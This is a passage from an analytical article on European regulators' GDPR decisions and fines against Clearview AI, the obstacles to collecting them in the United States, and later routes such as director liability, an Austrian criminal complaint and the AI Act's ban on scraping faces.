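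The French decision includes reasoning that is missing from the DSB's summaries. The CNIL treated a search result as a behavioural profile because the photographs and linked pages can show a person's habits, preferences and location. A customer who repeats the search later can also see what has changed. The CNIL held that Clearview processes the data solely for commercial purposes, even when its customers are police forces. It also reasoned that people who put photographs online may expect strangers to look at them, but not expect them to be used for facial recognition.

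The CNIL found that Clearview had no legal basis under Article 6, which was the DSB's fallback argument. It did not find a separate breach of Article 9, although it called the face vectors sensitive data when it set the fine. The Italian, Greek and Dutch authorities found breaches of both articles, as the DSB did. The Dutch authority was stricter than the DSB on legitimate interests. The DSB weighed Clearview's business interests and found them too weak, while the Dutch authority held that they do not qualify as legitimate interests at all, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024).

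Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands also faulted Clearview's handling of access requests, which was not among the violations in the Austrian decision. One French complainant received a partial answer only after seven letters and more than four months. Clearview's privacy policy also limited access to data collected in the previous 12 months, and the CNIL found no basis for this restriction.

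The national authorities' orders differed more than their findings. Italy's authority, the Garante, opened its case on its own initiative after press reports, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022). The Garante banned Clearview from scraping images of people in Italy and ordered the company to erase the data it already held on them.

The Greek case is closer to Austria's because it also began with one person's complaint. Homo Digitalis represented someone dissatisfied with Clearview's response to an access request, and also asked the authority to examine the company's practices as a whole. The Greek authority ordered Clearview to give the complainant access, and also imposed a ban and a deletion order covering everyone in Greece (EDPB, *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros*, 2022). The GDPR therefore does not prevent an authority from issuing a country-wide order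 after an individual complaint.

Clearview has defended itself by arguing that country-wide orders are difficult to carry out. Hoan Ton-That argued that the company could not delete French residents' data because a photograph does not reveal citizenship, although the French order covers people in France, whatever their citizenship. In the Hamburg case, which concerned one named person, Clearview told the authority it had deleted certain data.

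### How the authorities set the fines

For the most serious violations, the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Clearview did not tell the CNIL its turnover. But 4% would be more than €20 million only if turnover exceeded €500 million, and press reports had valued the whole company at €130 million in early 2021. France, Italy and Greece therefore almost certainly imposed the maximum.

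The Greek authority considered a reprimand before it fined Clearview. It chose the maximum fine for its symbolic weight, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with Italy's IrpiMedia. A Greek official told the reporters that the authority did not expect Clearview to pay.

The Dutch authority imposed a higher fine, totalling €30.5 million for several violations, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The authority considered Clearview's obstruction of people's access to their data particularly serious. It also concluded that the company had acted deliberately, because Clearview had continued after other European authorities penalised it.

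The €95.7 million does not include the British fine. The ICO originally proposed just over £17 million, according to Privacy International, and the final amount was less than half of that.

### Clearview's response

Solomon found that Clearview had not paid any of the EU fines by April 2025, and no payment has become public since. That April, Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reported that Italians' data were still on the company's servers.

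Clearview argues that the GDPR does not apply to it. Its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the Dutch decision “unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable” in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). The due process criticism looks weak. The Dutch authority said Clearview had not objected to the decision and could therefore no longer appeal the fine. In France, Clearview answered part of an initial questionnaire but ignored an order and two reminders and did not attend the hearing.

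Mulcaire's claim that the fine is unenforceable is much stronger.

### Collecting a fine in the United States

In Greece, the tax authority would normally collect the fine, but the data protection authority told Solomon that it could not start this process because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe. The other authorities have the same problem, so any attempt to collect a fine would have to go through the American courts.

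In *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, written for the European Data Protection Board, Kastlová (2024) concluded that trying to enforce a GDPR fine through American courts would very probably fail. Those courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that punish rather than compensate, and a GDPR fine clearly punishes. No treaty requires them to make an exception.

State law leads to the same result. Many states have adopted one of two model laws on recognising foreign money judgments, and both exclude fines and penalties, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*. Hinshaw's *GDPR and the Uniform Foreign Country Money Judgments Recognition Act* notes that a judge could still recognise a fine out of comity. Kastlová knew of no American court that had done this for a foreign penalty.

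A deletion order might be easier to enforce, because American courts regularly recognise foreign judgments that don't involve money. But the authority would have to show that its decision was final and that Clearview had received proper notice and a real chance to contest it. The court would also decide what remedy to grant, and it could refuse if it saw a conflict with freedom of expression.

Regulators have had difficulty even notifying Clearview of their decisions. Greece tried to serve its decision through its consulate in New York, but no Clearview representative came to receive it, according to a consular document from September 2024. Italy also tried through its consulate and got no reply. In April 2025 Guido Scorza, a commissioner at the Garante, said he was working with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US privacy regulator, to notify Clearview officially. He suggested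 that an American judge could then issue an enforcement order. Based on Kastlová's analysis, such an order is unlikely for the fine, but proper notice would remove one obstacle to enforcing the deletion order.

The FTC cannot simply enforce a European decision. Its cooperation agreements with the Dutch and Irish authorities are voluntary and cover only conduct that is illegal in both the United States and the partner country.

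Kastlová suggested that authorities could instead refer people to the courts to seek damages. A judgment awarding compensation would avoid the rule against enforcing foreign penalties. But each claimant would have to prove harm in court, so Clearview would owe a large sum only if many people sued and won.

### Daily penalties

The CNIL gave Clearview two months to comply with its October 2022 order, after which the company would owe €100,000 for each day of delay. Clearview sent no proof of compliance. According to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023), the CNIL imposed a penalty of €5.2 million in April 2023. That equals 52 days at the daily rate.

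A daily penalty puts pressure on a company that expects to pay eventually. If Clearview does not expect to pay the original €20 million, adding €5.2 million gives it little reason to change its behaviour. The Dutch penalties are also capped, so they stop growing once Clearview reaches the limit.

The debts could still make it risky for Clearview to enter the European market, because authorities could use local law to seize any assets it had in the EU.

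### A representative in the EU

Austria and Italy ordered Clearview to appoint an EU representative, and the Greek and Dutch authorities also found that it had broken the law by not having one. According to Solomon, Clearview never appointed one.

A representative could receive official letters, which would solve the problem the Greek consulate faced. But the authority needs Clearview's cooperation to get a representative, and having one would not by itself let the authority collect the company's money.

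The Dutch authority had already faced this problem with Locatefamily.com, a website run from outside the EU. It fined the operator €525,000 for not having an EU representative and then needed advice on how to collect the money. That fine is the main example in Kastlová's report.

### European customers

Authorities can act against a European customer without help from the United States. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they may not use Clearview and could face heavy fines if they did. Regulators in Sweden and Belgium had already faulted their countries' police forces for using the software, according to the National Law Review.

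This can keep the product out of Europe, but Europeans can still be in the database. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, and its American customers give it enough reason to keep collecting photographs from everywhere.

### The personal liability of directors

When the Dutch authority announced its fine, its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said it also wanted to hold Clearview's management personally liable. According to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*, Wolfsen argued that directors are already liable if they know their company is violating the GDPR and have the authority to stop it, but don't.

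Knowledge may be the easiest part to prove, because Clearview has publicly responded to the Dutch decision. Directors could say they believed the GDPR did not apply to them, but that belief is harder to defend now that several authorities have rejected it.

Fines against directors would also be difficult to collect. If a director lives in the United States, an American court would have the same reason to refuse enforcement as it would for a fine against the company. Personal liability would matter more to a director who travels to Europe or owns property there. The Dutch authority confirmed to Solomon in 2025 that it was investigating the directors' liability, but it has published few details. It has also urged lawmakers to consider criminal penalties.

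### The criminal complaint in Austria

Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add their own sanctions, and section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act makes certain misuse of personal data a crime. On 28 October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint under section 63 with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its managers.

The offence requires more than a breach of the GDPR. The offender must intend to enrich themselves or someone else unlawfully, or to harm another person's right to keep their data confidential. They must also use, publish or pass on data that they obtained unlawfully or had access to only through their work. The person the data describes must have an interest in secrecy that deserves protection. The maximum sentence is one year in prison or a fine of 720 daily rates, which depend on the offender's income.

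To show intent, noyb can point out that Clearview sells its searches for profit and continued after several authorities had found its processing unlawful. The secrecy requirement is harder to meet. Section 1 of the same Act rules out a protected interest in secrecy if data are generally available, which could cover photographs on public websites. The argument that failed under the GDPR could therefore help Clearview in a criminal court. The face vectors may be a better basis for a charge because nobody has published them, but prosecutors would have to show that Clearview "obtained" data it computed itself.

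Prosecutors can charge individual managers, and Austrian law allows courts to fine companies for offences by their decision-makers. Unlike data protection authorities, prosecutors can also use binding agreements between the United States and EU countries on mutual assistance in criminal investigations. Kastlová says these agreements could help with GDPR violations only if the violations amount to crimes.

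Extradition from the United States looks unlikely, however. The EU–US extradition agreement requires an offence punishable by more than one year in prison, and section 63 falls just short of that. Managers would be most at risk if they travelled to Europe, as noyb said.

The complaint from noyb only asks prosecutors to act, and by early December 2026 there was no public record of an investigation, a charge or a decision to drop the case. Some coverage, such as PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*, has overstated how far the case has progressed.

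### The AI Act's ban on scraping faces

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

The AI Act's ban describes Clearview's method almost exactly, and an authority could apply it without weighing the company's interests against anyone's privacy. But the ban probably adds little against Clearview itself. The AI Act mainly covers companies that supply AI systems in the EU, use them there or produce results for use there, and Clearview says it has no business in the EU. The GDPR, by contrast, can apply because of where the people in the photographs are. A fine under the AI Act would also be no easier to collect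 in the United States than one under the GDPR.

The Act may work better against services that depend on companies with a presence in Europe. An EU ban on AI nudification apps, which produce fake nude images of real people, took effect on 2 December 2026. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how the apps reach users through their platforms. Clearview sells directly to American police forces and does not need a European platform.
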